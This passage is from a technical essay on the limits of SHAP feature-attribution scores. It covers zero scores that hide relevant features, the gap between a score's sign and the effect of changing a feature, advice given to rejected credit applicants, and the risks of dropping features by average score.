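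Their first regression model replaces each cell of the four-cell table above with a square. Each feature now ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, where values of 0.5 or more correspond to 1 in the table and lower values to 0. The output is x₁ when x₁ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is x₂ + 1 when x₂ is at least 0.5 and x₂ − 2 when x₂ is lower. The average outputs over the four squares are 1, 1, 2 and −2, as in the table. At the input (1, 1), the average outputs that SHAP uses are again 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1, so the scores are again 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

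This model jumps at x₁ = 0.5, and one might hope that a smooth model would behave better. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant C limits how fast it can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × (distance between x and y).

Researchers use such limits to make neural networks resistant to tiny, deliberately misleading input changes. Létoffé and colleagues constructed a Lipschitz model from four pieces that meet without jumps. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, regardless of x₂, yet at (1, 1) the scores are again 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. They also sketch how to smooth the joins to make the model differentiable any number of times.

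The problem would remain if the model were less steep. The model is fairly steep, with an output of −14 in one corner, but dividing every output and the tolerance by 100 would make its slopes gentle and leave x₁'s score at zero. A Lipschitz limit constrains how much the output changes between neighbouring inputs, while SHAP averages over inputs that may be far apart.

### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, blame SHAP's value function and keep Shapley's formula. Their main proposal, which Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe in full, replaces the average output with a test:

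v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the four-cell example, v is 1 when x₁ is known and 0 otherwise. Revealing x₁ adds 1 in either order and revealing x₂ adds nothing, so the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Political scientists use the same calculation, called the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

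The corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a sufficient set can't make the set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, it contributes 1 whenever it arrives just after the rest of that set, so its average is positive. If it belongs to none, every sufficient set that contains it stays sufficient without it, so it contributes nothing in any order. The test also works for categories, because it depends only on whether the output stays the same.

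Corrected scores have this guarantee, but they don't show the size or direction of a feature's effect, because they are never negative and always add up to 1. Merrick and Taly's borrower could learn from them which features held the estimated risk at 0.28, but not which ones raised it above the average of 0.14 or by how much.

For regression models, the scores also depend on the tolerance. If the tolerance in the four-cell example is 1, an output of 2 counts as the same as an output of 1. Fixing x₂ at 1 is then also sufficient, so both features score 1/2, even though x₂ is irrelevant under a small tolerance.

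Scores that are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant are also harder to compute. Efficient algorithms can find exact SHAP scores for a family of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for that family as a whole, although it is easy for decision trees. Computing a score of this kind would settle whether the feature is relevant, so no efficient algorithm can do it for the whole family unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

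Létoffé and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for computing the corrected scores exactly, and estimate them by sampling with a program called nuSHAP. For complex models, even testing whether one set of features is sufficient takes too long, so nuSHAP runs the test on a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per image, compared with 281 seconds for the SHAP package, but it was slower than SHAP on some of the small datasets.

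The guarantee then holds only for the sample. If the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has exactly the applicant's income, income alone counts as sufficient, because no other row has the same income and a different prediction.

The two programs often rank features differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same top features in the same order, their average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers and 0.00 for the digits. The paper describes this as "essentially no correlation", which fits the digits but not the irises. Low agreement also can't show which ranking is better unless one already accepts relevance as the standard.

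### Whether the two measures should agree

Shapley values and relevance may describe different things, so a mismatch between them need not be an error. Huang and Marques-Silva list this among the criticisms they reply to. A SHAP score is a share of the gap between this output and the average output, so it depends on the model's outputs for other inputs. Relevance concerns what fixes this output. In the college example, the average prediction is 1.42 and the student's is 1. Knowing only that she studies science lowers the expected number of activities, because the model predicts the most activities for arts students outside the honours programme. The score of −0.5 is a fair explanation of why her prediction is below average, even though it doesn't show what fixes the prediction at 1.

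The critics' own example, a decision tree for meningitis, provides a good argument for Shapley values. The tree diagnoses meningitis in every patient with petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin. It also diagnoses it in one patient without them, because the patient is over five and lives in a rural area (being over five and not vomiting would also have been enough). Petechiae are irrelevant to this diagnosis, since the tree would have made it with or without them. Their absence still scores −0.14, three times the size of the scores for vomiting and area. A doctor could reasonably want to know that the absence of petechiae counted against the diagnosis, and logical relevance doesn't capture that.

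Relevance is also a strict standard. A set of features that preserves the output for all but one of a million inputs is not sufficient, even if the exception is a combination of values that no real person has. Shapley values are averages, so they are much less sensitive to such exceptions.

Huang and Marques-Silva answer that people take the scores to measure influence on the prediction being explained, and that the literature encouraged this reading. They quote a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, early proponents of Shapley values for explaining predictions, which says that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. They concede that the paper never defines "influence" and rely on the word's ordinary meaning. If "influence" instead means changing the value function v, the claim is the null-player property, and it holds. The four-cell example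 does not contradict it, because x₂ does change v. The counterexamples refute the claim in its ordinary sense but do not contradict Shapley's theorem.

Létoffé and colleagues go further and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. They quote defenders who point to discoveries in leading journals, and reply that popularity is no substitute for rigour. That is fair, but the counterexamples can't show which published conclusions are wrong. They do little to undermine a study that used scores to find patterns and then tested those patterns on new data. But no study can validly infer from a zero score that a feature played no part in a patient's prediction, even if the scores are exact and the model is smooth.

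Pointing out that Shapley values and logical relevance answer different questions doesn't help someone who confuses the two. Suppose x₁ in the four-cell example records an applicant's sex. The model then outputs 1 for everyone of one sex, whatever else is true of them, yet sex scores zero for the applicant at (1, 1). The zero is correct as sex's share of the gap between that applicant's output and the average, but a lender would be wrong to cite it to show that sex had no bearing on the decision.

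## Why a score does not say what changing the feature would do

Readers can misread nonzero scores too. Recently opened accounts scored +0.10 for Merrick and Taly's borrower, but this does not establish that another new account would raise the estimated risk of default. The score comes from comparing the model's output for this borrower with an average output. The effect of another account is the difference between the model's outputs for this borrower with and without that account.

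The same inference appears in *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), which trains a model to estimate the vertical transport caused by atmospheric processes too small for coarser models to resolve. The paper treats the sign of a Shapley value as a possible guide to how raising or lowering a feature would change the outputs.

### A counterexample with one feature

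Suppose a model predicts the risk of a disease from age alone. The ages 40, 50 and 60 are equally common, and the average prediction is 0.4.

| Age | Predicted risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 50 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 0 |

A person of 50 scores +0.2, yet the model would predict a lower risk if they were either 40 or 60, so no single sign could describe how their predicted risk changes with age. A person of 60 scores 0, yet their predicted risk would rise by 0.2 if they were 50. These scores are exact, and the model has only one feature, so interactions and correlations between features can't explain the mismatch.

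If a model has one feature, the score at x is f(x) − E[f(X)], while changing the feature from x to x′ changes the output by f(x′) − f(x). The output at x′ affects the score only through the average, where other outputs can offset it.

Even in a linear model, the sign of a score can differ from the sign of the feature's weight. Suppose again that each recently opened account adds 0.02 to the estimated risk, and that applicants have opened three on average. An applicant with one such account has a score of 0.02 × (1 − 3) = −0.04 because one is below the average, but opening another would raise the estimated risk by 0.02. For a linear model, dividing the score by xᵢ − E[Xᵢ] gives the weight, which shows the direction of the effect.

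The atmospheric paper makes a rougher correction of this kind by multiplying each Shapley value by the sign of the feature's deviation and averaging the products over many samples. For the age model, with deviations measured from the average age of 50, this gives (0.2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about +0.07. The positive result suggests that risk rises with age, even though it falls after 50.

The choice of comparison group can also reverse a score's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the comparison group, the average of x₂² is 13, and the score for x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12. In both cases the slope at x₂ = 4 is −8, so a small increase in x₂ lowers the output.

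Global rankings discard direction because they average absolute scores. If a model's output depends on x through x², and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, raising x increases the output on one side of zero and decreases it on the other. x can still rank near the top. *φ-Table* (2025) warns that readers of a ranking can too quickly assume that an important feature has a clear direction. It adds a coefficient and an interval for each selected feature, which can show that a feature is important but has no stable direction.

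### Identical scores, different responses

When features interact, two models can have the same output and the same scores at an input but respond differently to the same change. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). The features are independent and average zero. Both models output 3, and every feature scores 1 in both. But raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's.

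| Known before x₂ | Change when x₂ arrives, first model | Change when x₂ arrives, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 2 |
| Average over all orders (the score) | 1 | 1 |

In the second model, x₂ contributes 0 when x₃ is unknown and 2 when x₃ is known. Its score of 1 is the average of these two contributions. If x₃ were −1 instead of 1, raising x₂ would lower the model's output.

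Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a "Shapley residual" with each score. The residual is zero if the feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are known, and its size measures how far the contributions depart from that pattern. All the residuals are zero for the first model. For the second, x₁ has a residual of zero but x₂ and x₃ do not, which indicates the interaction. But a model with one feature has no interactions, so the residual would be zero for the age model above, even though its scores are just as misleading.

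Under conditional SHAP, correlated features cause a similar problem even in a linear model. Kumar and colleagues consider the model 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), where both features have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of α. The scores are 3 − α and 1 + α. When α is close to 1, both features score about 2, although changing x₁ alone still has three times the effect of an equal change to x₂ alone.

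### Why the scores can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They treat reading a score as a statistical test in which someone who sees only the scores has to choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that raising age by up to five years would increase the output, or that it would not.

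The test is judged by its sensitivity, the probability of answering "yes" when the right answer is yes, and its specificity, the probability of answering "no" when the right answer is no. Each is measured on the model in the class for which it is lowest. Ignoring the scores and answering "yes" with probability q gives a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

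The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the question concerns a limited range of the feature's values, while the baseline also includes values outside that range. Second, the model class is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with many different outputs outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

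The proof relies on the fact that the model's outputs outside the range can be chosen freely. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the input is 5, and we want to know what happens between 4 and 6. One model's output rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 over that range, and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Both output 0.5 at the input. If both output 0.25 everywhere else, each averages 0.3 overall, so x scores +0.2 in both. Changing the 0.25 to 0.75 raises both averages to 0.7 and makes both scores −0.2.

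A reader who sees the +0.2 cannot tell the rising model from the falling one, so they must say "yes" with the same probability q for both. The reader is then right with probability q for the rising model and 1 − q for the falling one. The other features' scores don't help, because adding the same function of those features to both models keeps their scores identical to each other.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a reader who knows nothing else about the model can't rely on a SHAP score to answer such a question. It doesn't show that a typical score is as uninformative as a coin toss, because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including models that training would rarely produce.

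Bilodeau and colleagues also state that, for a simple class of polynomials, the sign of the score is misleading at least a quarter of the time. Their proof relies on the baseline averaging zero, which they don't state as a condition, and the bound can fail for other baselines. For example, if a single baseline is very close to the input, the score is roughly the slope times the small difference between them. A reader who knows whether the baseline is above or below the input can then usually infer the right direction from the score's sign.

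Bilodeau and colleagues published experiments on trained neural networks alongside the theorems in January 2024. They tested whether attributions could support practical tasks such as recourse (finding a change that would improve a person's outcome) and detecting spurious features (those a model relies on although they have no real bearing on the task). The scores often did little better than guessing. Those networks are now old, but the proof does not depend on a model's size or age.

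### How much an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) addresses the broader question of whether an explanation rules out any behaviour of the model. It starts from the class of models that a user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one person rules out some of these models, and learning the explanation may rule out more.

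They call the explanation informative if it also narrows down what the model could output for other people. More exactly, they draw a random sample of inputs and list every pattern of outputs that the remaining models could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, it has a positive probability of shortening the list. It is uninformative if it almost never shortens the list, whatever the sample size.

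By this definition, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if their depth is limited. Apart from the average output, the scores for a person depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that person. If the features are continuous, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such input. A deep enough tree can then produce any outputs on the sample and still give the person the same scores. A tree of depth K can't always do this, because it has at most 2ᴷ leaves and so at most 2ᴷ different outputs.

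The negative result also holds for additive models whose component functions are trees of unlimited depth. In an additive model, a feature's score determines how far its component is above or below its average at the feature's current value, but does not determine the component at other values. Collecting more explanations does not help, since the theorem extends to any finite number of them.

The negative result has limits. It assumes continuous data, but features such as age in whole years or the answer to a yes/no question are discrete, so many people share the same value. It also considers only whether an explanation makes a model impossible. A user who knows that some models are much more likely than others could learn something from a score, and Günther and colleagues leave that case to future research.

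The positive result is also weak, because an explanation can be informative without being useful. An explanation is informative if it excludes some behaviour in a tiny region around the input, and a depth limit of 100 would satisfy the theorem. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm.

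### A doctor reads a plot for age

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, apply these ideas to a doctor who uses a model to predict chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and age has a SHAP score of −0.22. The doctor might make three assumptions:

- Stability: similar patients of a similar age have a similar score for age.
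- Extrapolation: a 53-year-old patient has an age score of zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older.
- Monotonicity: the scores increase with age, so the predicted risk increases with age.

The second and third assumptions come from a SHAP dependence plot, which shows each patient as a dot, with age on the horizontal axis and the score for age on the vertical axis. In the example, most patients around 43 have scores between −0.3 and −0.1, which supports the first assumption for this patient. But stability doesn't hold in general. In another plot, which shows a patient and the 50 most similar patients, some patients of almost exactly the same age have positive scores while others have negative ones.

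Extrapolation can fail even when the plot looks orderly. In one example, age scores rose with age among patients similar to the one being studied, but when the researchers varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose. The plot was misleading because the scores of other features can also change with age. To see how this happens, suppose a model has two features and the four kinds of patient below are equally common, so the average prediction is 0.43.

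| Patient | Predicted risk | Age score | Angina score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43, no angina | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| 53, no angina | 0.50 | +0.14 | −0.07 |
| 43, angina | 0.60 | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| 53, angina | 0.52 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

Age scores are positive for both older patients and negative for both younger ones, so a plot of age scores against age rises. Yet for a patient with angina, being ten years older lowers the predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.52. The plot doesn't show this drop because it includes only the age score, which rises by 0.04, and leaves out the angina score, which falls by 0.12.

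Extrapolation and monotonicity become valid if the model is additive. Suppose f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), where each g is a function of one feature. The interventional SHAP score of feature j is then gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)], whatever values the other features have. Subtracting one patient's score from another's cancels the average:

φⱼ(53) − φⱼ(43) = gⱼ(53) − gⱼ(43).

That is exactly how much the prediction would change if the 43-year-old were 53 and nothing else differed. If the scores rise throughout the plot, so does the predicted risk, at least at the ages shown.

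Additivity makes the plot reliable, but not a single score. The model that predicts risk from age alone is additive, yet its score of +0.2 at age 50 gives no information about age 60. Subtracting the score at 50 from the score at 60 gives 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is the correct change. Additivity also does not guarantee stability, because gⱼ could jump between 43 and 44.

Few real models are exactly additive, but a model may be nearly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove that it is if each feature's score hardly varies among patients with the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of d features, some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1 in the predicted risk. The guarantee is therefore useful only if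 the scores are very consistent, and because it limits only the average error, the error for an individual patient can be larger.

The researchers therefore also vary the age of each patient in the group, record how the prediction changes, and draw the largest and smallest changes as lines on the plot of age scores, as part of an "explanation card" for the doctor. If the two lines are far apart, the age scores are not a reliable guide to how the prediction changes with age.

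### What gradients and direct queries can answer

If a question concerns only tiny changes, the gradient answers it, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove. How tiny the changes must be depends on how quickly the slope itself can change. If the slope changes by at most β for each unit of x, then a step of size δ satisfies

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − f′(x)δ| ≤ βδ²/2,

so the slope gives the right direction for any step shorter than 2|f′(x)|/β. Suppose predicted risk is rising by 0.03 per year of age, and that slope can change by at most 0.002 with each further year. Over ten years, the risk must then rise by at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the direction is certain for any step of less than 30 years.

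Without a limit on how fast the slope can change, it could reverse immediately beyond the input. This is why Günther and colleagues find gradients uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if their steepness is limited. Gradients become informative when the slope's rate of change is also limited.

For larger changes, the simplest method is to change the input and run the model again. Running the one-feature age model at 50 and at 60 gives 0.6 and 0.4, a change that could not be determined from the score. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is defined, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

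If there are too many allowed changes to try them all, a random sample can still give useful evidence. If a fraction p of the allowed changes has the desired effect, the probability that n random trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.7% for p = 0.01 and n = 500. So if none of 500 random changes to income leads to approval, probably fewer than 1% of the allowed changes would, although a rare exception could exist.

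With a suitable baseline, an attribution score can also show what changing a feature would do. If the baseline is the same person at 60, the 50-year-old's score for age is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which is how much the predicted risk would fall at 60. This works whenever the input and the baseline differ in only one feature. If several features differ, their scores add up to the effect of changing all of them together, but one feature's score may not equal the effect of changing that feature alone.

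*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) develops this approach for changes in several features. It notes that SHAP explains a prediction relative to a background distribution, not a move from one input to another. Its method uses the inputs between a starting point and a target to divide the total change in output among the features and their interactions. Like a direct query, it describes how the model's output would change, which may differ from how the person's health or finances would change.

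### Scores as advice to rejected applicants

The difference between a score and the effect of a change matters in lending. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) says that lenders typically list the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. Such a list may accurately show what contributed to the decision, but an applicant could read it as a list of things to change. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) warns that acting on the most important features can be counterproductive, because they may not be the ones that lead to the desired outcome.

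Cheon and colleagues tested this on three public credit datasets. They trained several kinds of model, including logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each rejected applicant, they listed the four features with the largest scores and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. They excluded impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

| Dataset and model | Rejected applicants who could gain approval by changing one feature | Rejected applicants whose SHAP list included such a feature |
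|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3% | 17.7% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% |
| Give Me Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 56.7% |

The paper emphasizes that 77.3% of the SHAP lists for the HELOC logistic regression contained no helpful feature. But for 59.0% of the rejected applicants, no list could have contained one, because they needed to change several features at once or could not gain approval at all. The other 18.3% could have gained approval by changing one feature, but their lists included no such feature. In the German data, the lists omitted helpful features for almost everyone who could have been helped, partly because applicants could change only 9 of the 36 features. Leaving the unchangeable features out raised the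 share of lists with a helpful feature from zero to 34.9% for logistic regression.

Even when changing a listed feature would help an applicant, the list can mislead if it doesn't show which way to change it. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who could get the loan by changing income alone, but only by earning at least 581 less. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they reduced this to 66%, but not to 55%, and would approve them again at just over 50%. Few applicants would guess either result from a list of important features.

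A better attribution method could not fully solve the problem. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no single method can always point towards a helpful change and also avoid large jumps in its scores when the input changes slightly. Suppose a model approves people whose x is at most −1 or at least 1, and anyone can change x by up to 1. Someone at −0.1 can gain approval only by lowering x, and someone at 0.1 only by raising it, so scores that point the right way must be negative at −0.1 and positive at 0.1. If the scores vary smoothly, they must be zero somewhere in between, and a person there could gain approval but would get no direction from the score. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that a method could report several attributions instead of one.

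Testing each proposed change reduces the risk of bad advice. *An integrated explainable AI framework with counterfactual optimization for decision support* searches for changes that would alter predictions about which employees or customers will leave, giving priority to the features with the largest absolute SHAP scores. The search can reject a feature with a large score if changing it has no useful effect on the prediction. It could still miss a feature with a small score, even if changing that feature would alter the prediction.

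Cheon and colleagues replace attribution scores with direct queries to the model. Their responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to a feature that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, the model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness score of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. A zero here does mean that no permitted change to that feature alone would lead to approval. If every feature scores zero, the applicant can gain approval only by changing several features together, or not at all.

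## Dropping features whose average score is small

Data scientists also use attribution scores to choose which features to remove from a model. They rank the features by average absolute score over a dataset and delete those below a cut-off. The SHAP package's documentation defines a feature's global importance as this average, and the package's bar chart shows at most ten bars by default. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes using such a ranking to cut a credit model to 20 features.

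Dropping a feature because its average score is small assumes either that the trained model does not use the feature, so its outputs would stay the same without it, or that a model retrained without the feature would predict just as well. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of irrelevance, and either can hold without the other. A model that adds up two identical columns uses both, but a retrained model would predict just as well with only one. A linear model may not use a feature with a U-shaped effect, although a more flexible model would predict better with it.

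### Zero scores on the whole dataset

A model can use a feature even if that feature's SHAP value is zero for every row of the data, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. This can happen because interventional SHAP also runs the model outside the data support, meaning on combinations of feature values that never occur.

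The paper's main example has data on a ring in the plane, but a simpler example with four kinds of row is enough. The table below shows the outputs for these four kinds of row, which occur equally often in the data, and puts brackets around the outputs for combinations that never occur.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | (3) | −1 | (3) |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| x₁ = 2 | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |

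The model uses x₁ on real data, because when x₂ is 1 the output is −1 for x₁ = 0 and 1 for x₁ = 2. For the row (0, 1), the average output with neither feature known is 0. With only x₁ known, SHAP keeps x₁ at 0 and draws x₂ from the data, where half of the values are 1, a quarter are 0 and a quarter are 2. The average output is then ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 3 = 1. With only x₂ known, the average is 0. So x₁ adds 1 if it is revealed first and −1 if it is revealed second, and its score is the average of the two, 0.

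The row (2, 1) is the mirror image, and in the other two rows x₁ changes nothing in either order. The average absolute score is therefore 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Anyone who followed this ranking would delete x₁ and keep x₂, even though x₂ has the same value in both rows where the output isn't 0.

The scores cancel only because of the outputs in brackets, which no training example constrains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a linear program that searched for such outputs. The examples show that the inference is invalid, but not how often trained models behave this way.

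Their remedy is to compute the scores for every combination of values that the features take separately, which here means all nine cells. They prove that a feature scores zero in every cell if and only if the model's output does not depend on it in any of them. For two features the proof is short. Let v₀ be the average output with nothing known, and v₁(x₁) and v₂(x₂) the averages with one feature known. If x₁ scores zero everywhere, then in every cell

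[v₁(x₁) − v₀] + [f(x₁, x₂) − v₂(x₂)] = 0.

Averaging this equation over x₂ turns f(x₁, x₂) into v₁(x₁) and turns v₂(x₂) into a constant, so 2v₁(x₁) equals a constant. Therefore v₁ does not vary with x₁, and by the equation above, neither does f. The averaging is valid only if the equation also holds in the bracketed cells, so zeros on the real data are not enough. The proof is much harder with more features.

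The repair adds one step, which is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the scores and averaging their absolute values. In the example, about a quarter of the shuffled rows fall in the four corner cells, where x₁ scores 2 or −2, so its average absolute score rises from 0 to 0.5.

Average scores are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a bound for small ones. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and a feature's average score on shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. With five features and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.025, which allows a typical error of up to 0.16. With twenty features and the same ε, the bound is 0.4, which guarantees nothing useful because a constant output of 0.5 has a mean squared error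 of at most 0.25. The bound also applies to shuffled rows, and realistic rows may be a small share of those if the features are strongly correlated.

The guarantee extends to Kernel SHAP, with the limit raised to d²(ε + η), where η measures how far Kernel SHAP's results are from the values they would approach with unlimited data. The theorem holds even if those values differ from the exact SHAP scores, which is useful because nobody has bounded the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues still don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features. They offer the repair to people who use SHAP anyway, and the repair covers only the claim about the trained model.

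### One signal in several columns

Whether a retrained model would need a feature depends on what else is in the data. Suppose a lender records income five times, from the application form, a payslip, a bank statement, a tax return and a credit bureau, and the five columns always agree. The model's output is the sum of 0.1 times each income column and 0.2 times job tenure, which is independent of income. Every feature is −1 or 1, equally often. Income moves the output by 0.5 in either direction, but each income column has an average absolute score of 0.1, while job tenure has 0.2. Dropping every feature that scores below 0.15 removes all five income columns, which account for 86% of the variance in the model's output.

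Deleting one column at a time and retraining after each deletion would avoid this. If each new model split the credit evenly, the four columns left after the first deletion would score 0.125 each, and the three left after the second would score about 0.17 each, which is above the cut-off.

The model could equally well put the whole weight of 0.5 on the payslip column. The other four columns would then score zero under interventional SHAP, and the lender could delete them without harm as long as it kept the payslip column. But the lender would be wrong to conclude that tax returns carry no information about default, or that it has to keep paying for payslip checks when a bank statement would do.

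*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks on water systems, has real data of this kind, including 20 engineered copies of four sensor columns. When the researchers repeated their SHAP analysis, a copy of the temperature column moved above the original dissolved solids column in the ranking, but the total score for each column and its copies was stable. A random forest trained without the copies was still 99% accurate.

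In the same data, eight columns define the label that the model predicts, but four of them, which record chlorine and turbidity, together received 0.3% of the total score. Deleting every column that scored below 1% would have removed half of the columns that define the label.

The credit-scoring paper guards against correlated features by looking for strongly correlated pairs among the 25 highest-ranked features and removing the lower-ranked member of each pair unless it is in the top ten. This removes redundant features from the list, but it can't recover a signal spread over so many columns that none of them reached the top 25.

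### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

Chance can affect how attribution scores are split among correlated features. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, fits each decision tree to the errors left by the trees before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this concentrates the scores on whichever correlated feature the model uses first. If income and salary carry almost the same information, tiny numerical differences determine which of them the first tree uses. If it uses income, then income has a slight advantage in fitting the remaining errors, so later trees tend to use it too. With another random seed, salary might have received most of the credit.

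One experiment used a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As trees were added to a single model, the top feature's share of the group's score kept growing. The share stayed flat when scores were instead averaged across separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

They also measured how similar the rankings were across 50 runs, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. The simulated data had 50 features in ten correlated groups.

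| Data | One tuned model | One very large model | Average over separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.973 |
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, correlation 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | not reported | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | not reported | 0.978 |

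The differences in the simulated data are small, and the very large model was less stable even without correlation, so first-mover bias can't explain the whole gap. But the top of the ranking, which matters most to someone who keeps only the top features, is much less stable. At a correlation of 0.9, the top five features from one tuned model overlapped by about 55% between runs, compared with 86% for the averaged scores. Some of that variation came from generating new data for each run.

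For the breast cancer data, only the random seeds changed between training runs, so the low figure of 0.376 reflects only randomness in training. That dataset is an extreme case. It has 30 features, including a tumour's radius, perimeter and area, and 21 pairs have correlations above 0.9. On the housing data, where correlations are weaker, averaging made no statistically significant difference.

Averaging scores doesn't remove the ambiguity about which of several interchangeable features ranks higher. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are interchangeable, no ranking can do all three of the following: match the model it explains, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. If one good model relies more on income and another equally good one relies more on salary, a ranking that matches each model has to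 change between them, unless it ties the two features. The paper also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

When two features carry the same information, deleting one usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The greater risk is that people will wrongly conclude the deleted feature is unimportant. For example, a researcher might drop a tumour's perimeter and report that it is unimportant, when another run might have led them to report the same about its radius.

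### Features that matter to few people

An average can also be small because a feature matters for only a few people. Suppose a linear model adds 0.3 to the estimated risk of the 2% of applicants with a recent bankruptcy, and 0.04 to that of the half who have a phone contract. Bankruptcy scores +0.294 for the applicants who have one and −0.006 for everyone else, so its average absolute score is 0.012. The phone contract scores +0.02 or −0.02, so its average is 0.02 and it ranks above bankruptcy.

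Averaging the squared scores reverses the order, with 0.0018 for bankruptcy and 0.0004 for the phone contract, because squaring gives more weight to large scores. Another option is to average within groups, and the SHAP package can draw separate bars for user-defined groups. Grouping helps only if the user already suspects which group to look at.

Averages for rare features are also imprecise, since a sample of 1,000 applicants would contain only about 20 bankruptcies. Whitehouse and colleagues note that people have used average absolute and squared scores to select features without any method for computing confidence intervals, and they provide such a method. Without an interval, an analyst can't tell whether a feature just below the cut-off would also fall below it in another sample.

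### Retraining without the feature

The direct way to find out whether a retrained model would need a feature is the leave-one-covariate-out importance mentioned earlier, or LOCO for short. As a formula, it is

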